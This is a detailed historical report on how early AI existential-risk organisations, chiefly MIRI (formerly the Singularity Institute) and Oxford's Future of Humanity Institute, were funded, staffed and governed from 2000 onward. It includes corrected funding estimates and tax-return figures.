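# Funding, staffing and institutional ties of early AI risk research organisations

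## Which organisations were these, and how much money did they have?

Between 2000 and about 2017, a small group of organisations in the United States and Britain studied whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and how people might prevent one. Their central worry was a machine far more capable than its makers that pursues a badly specified goal. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, surveyed the field in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to that survey, mainstream computer scientists gave the idea limited attention before 2015. The organisations therefore relied on private gifts, academic grants and, in several cases, support from a host university.

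Most of these organisations placed AI under the wider heading of existential risk. The risk researcher Seth Baum described two common definitions of the term to the charity evaluator GiveWell in *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013). The narrow definition covers only threats that could kill every human being. The broader one, used by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, also includes events that people survive but that permanently destroy most of what humanity could have achieved. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term still, and some writers apply it to the Second World War. Because an institute for existential risk also worked on pandemics or nuclear war, its whole budget can't be counted as AI funding.

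Many donors and staff came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of them concluded that protecting the long-run future was among the best of these.

### The organisations in order of founding

The oldest organisation is the Singularity Institute, a US charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. By 2014 it had a narrow technical research programme and little interest in deep learning, the method behind most later progress in AI.

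Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 and ran it until the university closed it in 2024. Its staff worked mainly on what they called macrostrategy, the study of which developments will shape humanity's long-term prospects.

Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. It has always been much smaller than the two older organisations.

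The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was announced in 2012. Its co-founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave heavily to MIRI. In the autumn of 2013 CSER had only a board and one employee, whom it shared with FHI. Baum described its founders as using their influence and "the Cambridge brand" to attract attention and important people.

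Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US charity set up in 2014 that brings researchers together and makes grants. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, dates two university centres to 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to August, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge to October. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, led the Berkeley centre.

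### Who employs, who pays, who can refuse

MIRI is an independent charity, so it employs its own staff, holds its own bank account and answers to its own board. If the director wants to hire somebody without a degree, only the board can object. The drawback is that no parent institution will cover the shortfall when donations fall.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) resembles MIRI from the outside but has a different legal position. It describes itself as a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that lends its tax-exempt status to smaller groups. A fiscal sponsor receives each group's donations, keeps its accounts and, in many such arrangements, legally employs its staff. The sponsor's directors therefore hold a veto, which the smaller group's donors may never notice.

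FHI, CSER and the two centres founded in 2016 were university units, which normally have no legal existence of their own. The university signs the grant agreement, holds the money and employs the researchers, usually on fixed-term contracts that end with the grant. It may also keep a share of each grant as overhead for buildings and administration. The director of a unit can choose a candidate, but the department or faculty above usually has to approve the post, and it can refuse or delay. In return, researchers get a university address, a library and colleagues in other subjects.

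FLI is legally a charity, like MIRI, but much of its money pays for work by people it does not employ. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015), a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, describes how this worked. In the first half of 2015 FLI invited research proposals for the first wave of a $10m programme that Elon Musk funded, and planned to award about $6m. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Passing on a donor's gift in this way is called regranting. FLI could decide which proposals to support, but each winner's university remained the employer and kept its own say over appointments.

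The terms of a gift matter as much as the recipient's legal form. An organisation may spend unrestricted funding on any of its work, while a restricted grant pays for a stated project. In an interview in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, said that FHI won academic grants reliably enough to survive, but that the grants often pulled its work towards the funders' interests and away from its own core questions. Staff also lost time to repeated applications. Shulman had an interest in attracting less restricted money to FHI, but academics who depend on project grants often make the same complaint.

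### Farquhar's count of the money

Sebastian Farquhar made the fullest contemporary attempt to add up this funding, in a post on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reprinted the post as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

He included the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, which he identified from their own descriptions or through people in the field. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as research on verification, control, auditing or transparency by computer scientists who had other reasons for doing it. Both exclusions are defensible, but they mean his totals cover a self-identified community rather than all the research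 that might make AI safer.

Farquhar also tried to record money in the year it was spent rather than the year a donor announced it. Because university offices take months to process grant money, he assumed no spending from FLI's grants in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. To avoid counting regranted money twice, he listed it under the organisation where the work took place. For example, Musk's and Open Philanthropy's money for a strategic AI research centre at Oxford reached the university through FLI, but he listed it under FHI.

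His estimates, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Field of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
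| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | no figure |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

He also gave a higher forecast for 2017, $10.5m, in a chart. This report swaps the ethics and outreach labels from his published table because he seems to have mixed them up. His underlying spreadsheet assigns the $1.10m for 2017 to ethics projects at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, Duke and Oxford.

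Two organisations account for the whole $1.75m for 2014: MIRI with $0.95m and FHI with $0.80m. The total nearly doubled in 2015. MIRI grew by $0.7m, and Farquhar also counted $0.7m for company researchers, whom he had not included for 2014. Growth in 2016 came largely from FLI's grants to university researchers and further hiring in industry. Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety by then.

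The four largest technical teams had about a dozen people between them. MIRI's was the largest at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75m, as much as Farquhar had found in the entire field two years earlier. Google DeepMind, the London AI company, probably came second with three to four full-time equivalents, which count part-time workers as fractions of a full post. Farquhar put OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI laboratory, at 0.5 to 1.5 each. He described MIRI as the only non-profit doing technical research, but that holds only because he classed OpenAI, also a non-profit at the time, as industry.

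### How far the numbers hold up

The figures for 2014 are the easiest to check, and they are roughly right. Early that year, Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of FHI and MIRI at about $1.1m each, or $2.2m together. The FHI figure covered twelve full-time equivalents, Oxford's overhead, conferences and research on risks other than AI, so a figure for AI alone should be lower. The MIRI figure came from its tax return for 2012.

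The industry figure is the weak part of Farquhar's estimate. He had no company accounts, so he talked to some of the researchers and to people outside the companies, guessed what share of their time each researcher spent on safety, and multiplied by a guessed $300,000 per person, including overheads and computing. Industry made up about a quarter of his 2016 total. Halving the cost per person would lower the total to about $5.8m, and doubling it would raise the total to about $8.2m.

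The guesses about staff time look less reliable than the guess about cost. Farquhar's 2016 figure for DeepMind is $1m, enough to pay more than three people for a full year, yet he noted that most of the new staff had arrived at the end of the year. If he had repeated his 2015 figure of $0.4m, the field's total would have been about $6m. His 2015 figure for OpenAI is $150,000, equivalent to half a researcher for a full year, although it was founded only that December. Farquhar knew that the method could mislead. Several researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and FLI to the companies, and each move raised measured spending without necessarily producing more research.

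Farquhar's figure of more than 50 organisations is harder to accept. His spreadsheet has 45 lines, and because some institutions appear several times, they cover only about 33 separate bodies. Of these lines, 31 are individual FLI awards, which together account for about $1.7m of spending in 2016, with most between $10,000 and $100,000 for the year. The sudden breadth of the field was therefore largely the result of one grant round, and giving a professor a two-year award for checking the safety of neural networks did not create an AI risk organisation. The list also omits CSER. Farquhar made a smaller error in the text, reporting that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, when his own table shows a rise from $0.93m to $1.50m, or about 60 per cent.

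Two totals for 2017 have circulated ever since. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese (updated January 2024), cites Farquhar's post for spending of about $9m, but the chart in the post shows $10.5m. Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian charity that teaches reasoning skills. Farquhar's table lists its 2017 spending as to be determined. For the chart he assumed $1m, roughly the charity's whole budget, although he had counted only $40,000 of its work for 2016. Adding $1m to $9.09m gives $10.09m, and neither the post nor the spreadsheet explains the remaining $0.4m.

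The lower figure is better for comparison with earlier years, and implies growth of just under 40 per cent in 2017, compared with 60 per cent in the chart. Both figures are forecasts, which Farquhar made in February from 2017 data he called "a very loose guess". He had not asked the new centres how fast they could hire, and he left out the next round of FLI grants. His figures also exclude large gifts made later in the year. *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, records that Open Philanthropy granted $30m to OpenAI and $3.75m to MIRI in 2017, whereas Farquhar forecast $0.45m for OpenAI's safety team. The two OpenAI figures measure different things, because the grant went to a company-sized laboratory whose main business was building AI, but a few donors' decisions could plainly make any such forecast wrong.

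Read with these corrections, the estimates support a field of just under $2m in 2014 and something between $5.5m and $8m in 2016.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

Sums of that size are now small for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and were on course to pass $1bn in 2026; in August 2026 alone it committed $352m. Entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory that the grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date, add up to about $566m in 2025 and an expected $1.85bn in 2026. Some of that money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the totals leave out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which Farquhar tried to include. Staff numbers have grown more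 slowly than budgets. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. He judged team sizes from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and one reader argued from his repeated upward revisions that he was still missing a third to a half of the people. His figures for the early years are too high. They imply about 50 people in 2015 because he projected each organisation's present size back to its founding, and he accepted the objection of a reader who remembered thirty at most.

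## How did the Singularity Institute pay and recruit people outside a university?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then 20, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with two patrons, Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made their money on the internet. Yudkowsky was its only researcher at the start. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax forms said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a machine whose goals stay benevolent as it grows more capable, and the "singularity" was the upheaval he expected once machines could improve themselves. The founders therefore planned to study the dangers as part of building a Friendly AI.

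In the spring of 2001 the US tax authority recognised the institute as a public charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts from taxable income. Yudkowsky announced this in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity. He invited donations by cheque, credit card or PayPal.

The Atkinses still paid for the research, giving Yudkowsky a fellowship of $24,000 a year and letting him live rent-free on property they owned. They had to stop in November 2002 because of their own money troubles. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that an earlier donor had covered four more months, after which he would need about $32,000 a year to live as before. If nobody came forward, he would spend his savings and then look for a job that left him some energy for the work.

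He did not expect a big foundation to provide funding. Most had narrow fields of interest and slow grant cycles, he wrote, and their committees were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought a small foundation whose founder could decide alone was more promising, and individuals more promising still. He was largely right, as most of the money came from individuals and from foundations controlled by one rich person until Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016.

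Yudkowsky was also a director of the institute, so he was asking for his own pay. Under a rule he called voluntary, the institute could fund the fellowship only with money that a donor had released specifically for it. The tax returns are consistent with that. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the filings for 2002 to 2009, reports that Yudkowsky's pay was entered as research grants until 2005, with a note that no public funds had paid for them, and as salary from 2006. At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,450 in hand, roughly what he had estimated for one year of his support.

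### Thiel and the matching campaigns

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor, soon became its most important donor. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the campaign closed. Matching gave small donors a reason to give before the deadline and let Thiel see whether other people supported the institute.

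The next campaign was more ambitious and probably failed. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported a $400,000 match with Thiel's backing. The announcement in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) included thanks to "matching fund donors", in the plural. The tax returns also suggest more than one matching donor, since they record $125,000 from Thiel that year, $123,000 from Robert Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. These gifts made up most of the institute's public support for 2007, so the campaign can't have raised the $800,000 that a full match would have brought in that year. One supporter later recalled that it was less than halfway to its target at the deadline.

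Smaller targets worked better, partly because the institute could now appeal to readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that Yudkowsky had opened in February 2009. In *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* (2010), a LessWrong thread, readers reported gifts of $10 and $250 as a $100,000 campaign neared its target. The following winter Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations, with a deadline of 20 January 2011 set in MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). LessWrong readers who announced a gift could expect upvotes, and one joked in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* that the institute was "selling karma points". MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) confirmed that donors had given the full $125,000, which the match raised to $250,000.

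Yudkowsky's fiction reached people his essays did not. In February 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first heard of the institute through the novel, according to surveys that Timelines Wiki cites.

Thiel kept giving in these years. At an event in San Francisco, he presented other wealthy people with eight unusual charities, including the institute. His foundation would match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per charity. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reported an audience of about 200, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching money from the evening.

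### The accounts given to GiveWell in 2011

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, asked the Singularity Institute what it did and what it cost. His main source was Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme. Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, corrected the notes before GiveWell published them.

The institute had four full-time employees. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000, for a total of $226,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Murray put total spending at around $500,000, which left less than $100,000 for everything else.

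Fellows received little or no pay beyond room and board. Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received $1,500 a month, and the others received no stipend. A correction in the notes replaces an earlier statement that every fellow received $1,500. The three stipends used $4,500 of the programme's $15,000 a month, so most of the money must have gone on housing, food and other costs. Each stipend came to $18,000 a year, less than the Atkinses had given Yudkowsky almost a decade earlier.

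Murray estimated the institute's income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was 36 to 50 per cent of the total.

The institute's 2010 tax return changes this picture somewhat, although the spending estimate still holds. The institute took in $914,898 that year and spent $644,669, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database of charity filings. Those figures include the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, which Murray described as slightly more than paying for itself. If the $158,891 of programme income on the return came from the Summit and the Summit's costs roughly matched it, everything else cost about $490,000.

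The income estimate was too low even without the Summit, because gifts alone came to $756,002. If Thiel's $250,000 fell within the calendar year, he supplied about 33 per cent of gifts and 27 per cent of all income. Willey had warned Karnofsky by email that receipts were $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher in 2010, but they agreed to leave the rough figures in the notes. The often-repeated figure of up to half for Thiel's share is probably wrong, though the charity still depended on him heavily.

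Murray also said that the institute had no immediate plans for more money. A project to build a Friendly AI might eventually cost several million dollars a year, but the institute could not use that kind of budget until the groundwork was done and it had the right team of researchers.

### Recruiting without degrees

The Singularity Institute recruited from its own readers. Unlike a university department, it could not draw on candidates whom university departments had already trained and examined. Few of its researchers held research degrees, and Yudkowsky had never attended university.

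The institute's first readers belonged to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence that started in February 2000. In 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book about rationality to attract talent. Much of that writing eventually appeared as blog posts, first on *Overcoming Bias*, which the economist Robin Hanson had launched, and then on LessWrong. Many later visiting fellows discovered the institute through LessWrong.

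The Singularity Institute recruited readers through two programmes. Summer internships started in June 2008, and visiting fellowships, which brought in students and others for a few weeks or months, started in 2009. Several participants wrote papers, and staff and fellows presented some of them at conferences on computing and philosophy in Europe and Asia. Murray told Karnofsky that the fellowships had brought in almost enough donations to cover their cost, so they must have attracted supporters as well as researchers.

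People who did well in a short trial could rise very fast. Willey arrived as an intern in September 2009 and was chief operating officer by April 2010. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Nate Soares joined the research staff in March 2014 and took over from Muehlhauser in June 2015. A university would almost certainly not have allowed any of these promotions, because its appointment rules require qualifications and experience first. The institute could decide after watching someone work, but it drew its candidates mostly from people whom Yudkowsky's writing had already persuaded, and no outside examiner checked its choices.

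Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research from September 2007, was an exception because he was an established AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics. He ran OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI that the institute and his company Novamente supported. In the summer of 2008, Google's programme for student programmers funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog. The arrangement brought in outside labour, but it also meant the institute was supporting a project to build the technology whose dangers it warned about. Goertzel's work at the institute ended in 2010.

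### Advisers, associates and a day at Stanford

The institute could not offer university titles, so it relied on the reputations of people associated with it. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of that April's Wikipedia article, names four members of its advisory board: Nick Bostrom of Oxford, Thiel, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute. Only Bostrom held a university post. Advisers lend their names and sometimes their time, but they don't supervise research or answer for its quality. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and popular writer on the singularity, joined the board of directors in 2007, which gave him a stronger legal position than the advisers had.

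Research associates were closer to academic colleagues. They worked with the staff on technical problems while keeping another job or living elsewhere. In its 2016 fundraising appeal, the institute, which had become MIRI, reported that it was paying five associates and two interns as contractors alongside seven technical employees. Two earlier associates, Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász, had by then agreed to join full-time. MIRI's fellows and associates also co-authored two papers at that year's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected academic meeting. One co-author, Stuart Armstrong, received his main support from FHI.

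The first Singularity Summit took place on Stanford's campus on 13 May 2006. The institute ran the event and had set it up with Kurzweil and Thiel. On that record, Stanford provided the venue for a one-day public conference. The university did not employ the institute's researchers, and the event gave them no academic post there. A talk that staff gave at Stanford in 2005 was an equally slight connection. The Summit moved to San Francisco in 2007 and San Jose in 2008, and later alternated between New York and San Francisco.

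The Singularity Summit brought the institute into contact with scientists, investors and journalists who had no other reason to meet its staff. Attendance was free at first, and the 2007 event cost $101,577 to run. From 2008 the institute charged for registration and accepted sponsors. By 2010 the conference was making a small surplus, and in 2011 programme income, mostly from the Summit, was $282,134, or 30 per cent of all revenue.

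### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, about 19 per cent of the $631,794 it took in that year. The 2010 return implies that the institute began the new year with net assets of only about $170,000, so the theft equalled about 70 per cent of what remained.

Willey discovered the theft two months into her internship in administration, when she noticed discrepancies in the accounts that everyone else had missed. The contractor's job had required access to the bank accounts, and nobody else had been checking how the contractor used it. By the end of the year, the institute had made Willey its chief compliance officer, responsible for its finances and legal obligations.

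The institute then changed who could see and move its money. Supporters discussing the case in the comments on *SIAI—An Examination* said that board members could now view bank transactions online at any time and reviewed them at monthly meetings. By 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer seem to have had full access to the accounts. The institute also pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others. Well over a year later most of the money was still missing, although the institute eventually recovered some of it.

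By 2011 the board consisted of three recent major donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky. (The Wikipedia article that spring still listed Kurzweil, but it may have been out of date.) Donors have an interest in stopping theft, and the three could outvote the two insiders. The arrangement also gave donors legal control of the institute, and they have kept some of that control. Evans, who had helped fund the 2010-11 match, chaired the board by 2014. He was still a member in 2024, as was Blake Borgeson, another donor of more than $500,000.

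Access controls can prevent a repeat of the theft, but they don't show outsiders whether the accounts are sound. In 2012 a LessWrong reader reported that a friend who was studying accounting had looked for an outside examination of the institute's books and found none. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists an independent accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and an audit for each year since. In a review, the accountant mainly asks questions and checks whether the figures are plausible, while an auditor also tests them against bank records and other evidence. The institute therefore operated for more than a decade without publishing a review or an audit, and for sixteen years before its first audited year.

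### Muehlhauser's reforms

Muehlhauser had noticed the institute's disorganisation as an intern. As executive director, he began by telling donors more about its work. He answered supporters' questions in a two-part series. The institute published progress reports, a monthly newsletter from the summer of 2012, and a strategy paper in April 2013. Donors could now compare what the staff had promised with what they delivered. This had been difficult when, as Murray admitted to Karnofsky, the institute kept changing direction.

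He also narrowed its work. Rationality training moved to a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, in 2012. In December the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute promised to put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", which would not be used for day-to-day expenses.

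The newsletter did not give the Summit's sale price. The tax returns record $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in the previous two years. Much of this may have come from the Summit, but the summary figures do not identify the assets. Programme income fell from $295,086 to $1,203 after the conference was sold. The institute gave up a well-known public event and a lot of revenue, but not much profit.

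On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name reflected a shift to technical research from promoting interest in the singularity and running a conference about it. It also ended any confusion with Singularity University. Michael Anissimov, who had handled publicity, left that month. Small workshops on logic, probability and self-reference, which began in November 2012, replaced the Singularity Summit as the main gatherings and became another way to find researchers.

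Spending fell by 47 per cent in 2013, from $1.31m to $0.70m, and MIRI finished the year with more than $1m of new savings. In 2014 Muehlhauser earned $67,000, while Yudkowsky, who nominally worked under him, earned $103,120.

### Cryptocurrency, Open Philanthropy and the reserves

The returns from 2010 onwards show how the finances changed. Income includes asset sales, and all figures are in millions of dollars.

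| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
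| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

Until 2016, a few hundred individual donors provided most of MIRI's funding. Soares (2015) reported that 263 people gave $631,957 in that summer's campaign, an average of $2,400 each. The autumn 2016 campaign raised $589,248 from 251 people, short of its $750,000 target. Grants supplied only $167,000 of about $1.6m in funding in 2015. This donor base was broader than Thiel's patronage but grew slowly, and MIRI wanted to expand to 13 to 17 technical researchers on a budget of $3m to $4m a year.

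Cryptocurrency brought much larger sums. In about January 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment system, gave $500,000 worth of its currency, XRP. If MIRI booked the gift in 2014, it made up 40 per cent of that year's donations. The 2014 return shows a loss of $129,329 on asset sales, which a fall in XRP's price might explain. At the end of 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were near a peak, a campaign raised more than $2.5m, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

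Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, $500,000 for one year, in August 2016, despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. MIRI (2016) described the grant as the largest it had received to date, and Borgeson had just given another $300,000. Open Philanthropy then awarded $3.75m over three years in 2017, $2.1m over two years in 2019 and $7.7m over two years in 2020. These multi-year grants let MIRI offer researchers jobs without depending on the next fundraising campaign, which matching drives had never allowed.

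In 2021 MIRI received $25.8m in donations, more than it had received from 2010 to 2019 combined. Much of this probably came from one anonymous Ethereum investor. MIRI places that person above Open Philanthropy on a list of its largest donors that is otherwise ordered by amount, which suggests the investor gave more than the $15.9m that MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists for Open Philanthropy. The same page lists $5.4m from Buterin and about $1.6m each from Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation. Some of its totals include matching funds unlocked by a donor's gift, so they can exceed what the donor gave.

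MIRI ran no fundraiser for the next few years and spent its savings. Over the three years to 2024 it spent $18.7m and took in $5.3m. In a new appeal, MIRI (2025) explained that it had changed its purpose again. Technical research was its main focus until about 2022, but since then it has mostly tried to warn the public and politicians against building superintelligence. It expected to spend $7.1m in 2025 and to have $10m left at the end of the year. Its median forecast for spending in 2026 was $8m, and it wanted to keep two years of spending in reserve.

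MIRI sought $6m in that appeal and raised $3.4m. About 350 donors gave $1.8m, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that Tallinn largely finances, matched $1.6m. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported another $10m from Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, and $2.9m from an anonymous donor. MIRI said that its reserves had roughly tripled. All these gifts and the expected $10m add up to about $26m, which is 2.6 times the expected amount and enough for a little over three years at the forecast rate.

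MIRI's pay has changed as much as its income. No university salary scale applies to MIRI, and it has paid both low and high salaries. Soares earned $70,000 for running the organisation in 2016. In 2021 the programmer Edward Kmett earned $599,902, while the next two highest-paid employees on the senior payroll each earned about $208,000. Yudkowsky's pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, when the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, earned $241,531. The published summaries of the returns do not include a reason for the increase.

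## How was the Future of Humanity Institute financed inside Oxford, and why did it close?

Like the Singularity Institute, FHI began with money from a rich man interested in the future. But its donor, James Martin, gave the money to Oxford University, so Bostrom could hire people and spend grants only through the university's offices.

### James Martin's gift

Martin had made a fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books. In 2005 he gave Oxford over £70m, then the largest gift in its history. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes how a small part of it reached Bostrom, who was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and Bostrom argued his case to the university's development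 office. FHI staff liked to tell how Oxford had seated Bostrom beside Martin at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom can no longer remember when each dinner took place, Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*.

The gift also paid for the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, a group of research institutes that cuts across Oxford's faculties. FHI got enough seed funding for a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, later wrote the institute's official history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). It describes FHI's role in the School as looking for long-term, overarching problems while the other institutes took narrower ones. Martin, who died in 2013, took a special interest in this work and promoted it on his visits to Oxford.

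The School funded FHI, but FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, whose staff interviewed its job candidates and handled its accounts. This division mattered little while FHI was small.

### Income up to 2016

Sandberg lists four main sources of money for the years before Open Philanthropy became the chief funder.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–12 | £1.30m | 31% |
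| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–14 | £1.20m | 29% |
| Amlin, an insurance company | 2013–16 | £0.90m | 22% |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76m | 18% |
| Total | | £4.16m | 100% |

He sums this up as 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors, which matches the amounts. It is unclear only whether the £760,000 includes a further £225,000 that a private donor gave to the Future of Technology programme. If it does not, the shares become 57, 21 and 22 per cent, which round to the same split.

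If each grant was spread evenly over its period, FHI had around £700,000 a year in 2013 and 2014. This is close to the $1.1m budget estimate that Open Philanthropy reported early in 2014.

The split is a misleading picture of FHI's total income because it leaves out grants that researchers won in open competition. The European Union funded the ENHANCE project from 2006 to 2008. FHI researchers won $1.8m in FLI's first grant round in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2m for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. The FLI and European Research Council awards were together worth about £2.6m at 2015 exchange rates. Including them in full would reduce the Martin School's share to below 40 per cent, although researchers spent much of that money after 2016.

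None of this was an endowment. Every source had an end date, and Bostrom had to replace each one before it ran out.

### Research that paid the bills

FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford team studied ways of improving people's thinking. Sandberg recalls that the team produced what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about more. Enhancement remained a major subject for several years. By about 2010 FHI's members had concluded that it would matter less in the near future than AI or global catastrophes, and most moved on.

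Money was short in these early years, and staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to cover their costs. They also felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as proper scholarship. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, so candidates needed work that they could understand. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom but produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that people may have written a fair amount of this to satisfy grants.

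This way of working could also put off better donors. Sandberg quotes an online comment from someone at FHI who feared that private donors would see the less relevant work and decide not to give.

Amlin funded research into the risk created by insurers' reliance on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes. An error in one model could hurt many insurers at once, much as shared mistakes had spread through the banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI and Amlin studied this risk together and produced a system for scoring it in 2015. Sandberg believes this was the first industry collaboration in the history of Oxford philosophy. He also admits that it was "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed the work to another Oxford institute. Ough places the insurance research in FHI's early days, but it began eight years after the founding, when FHI was fairly well known and still needed such contracts.

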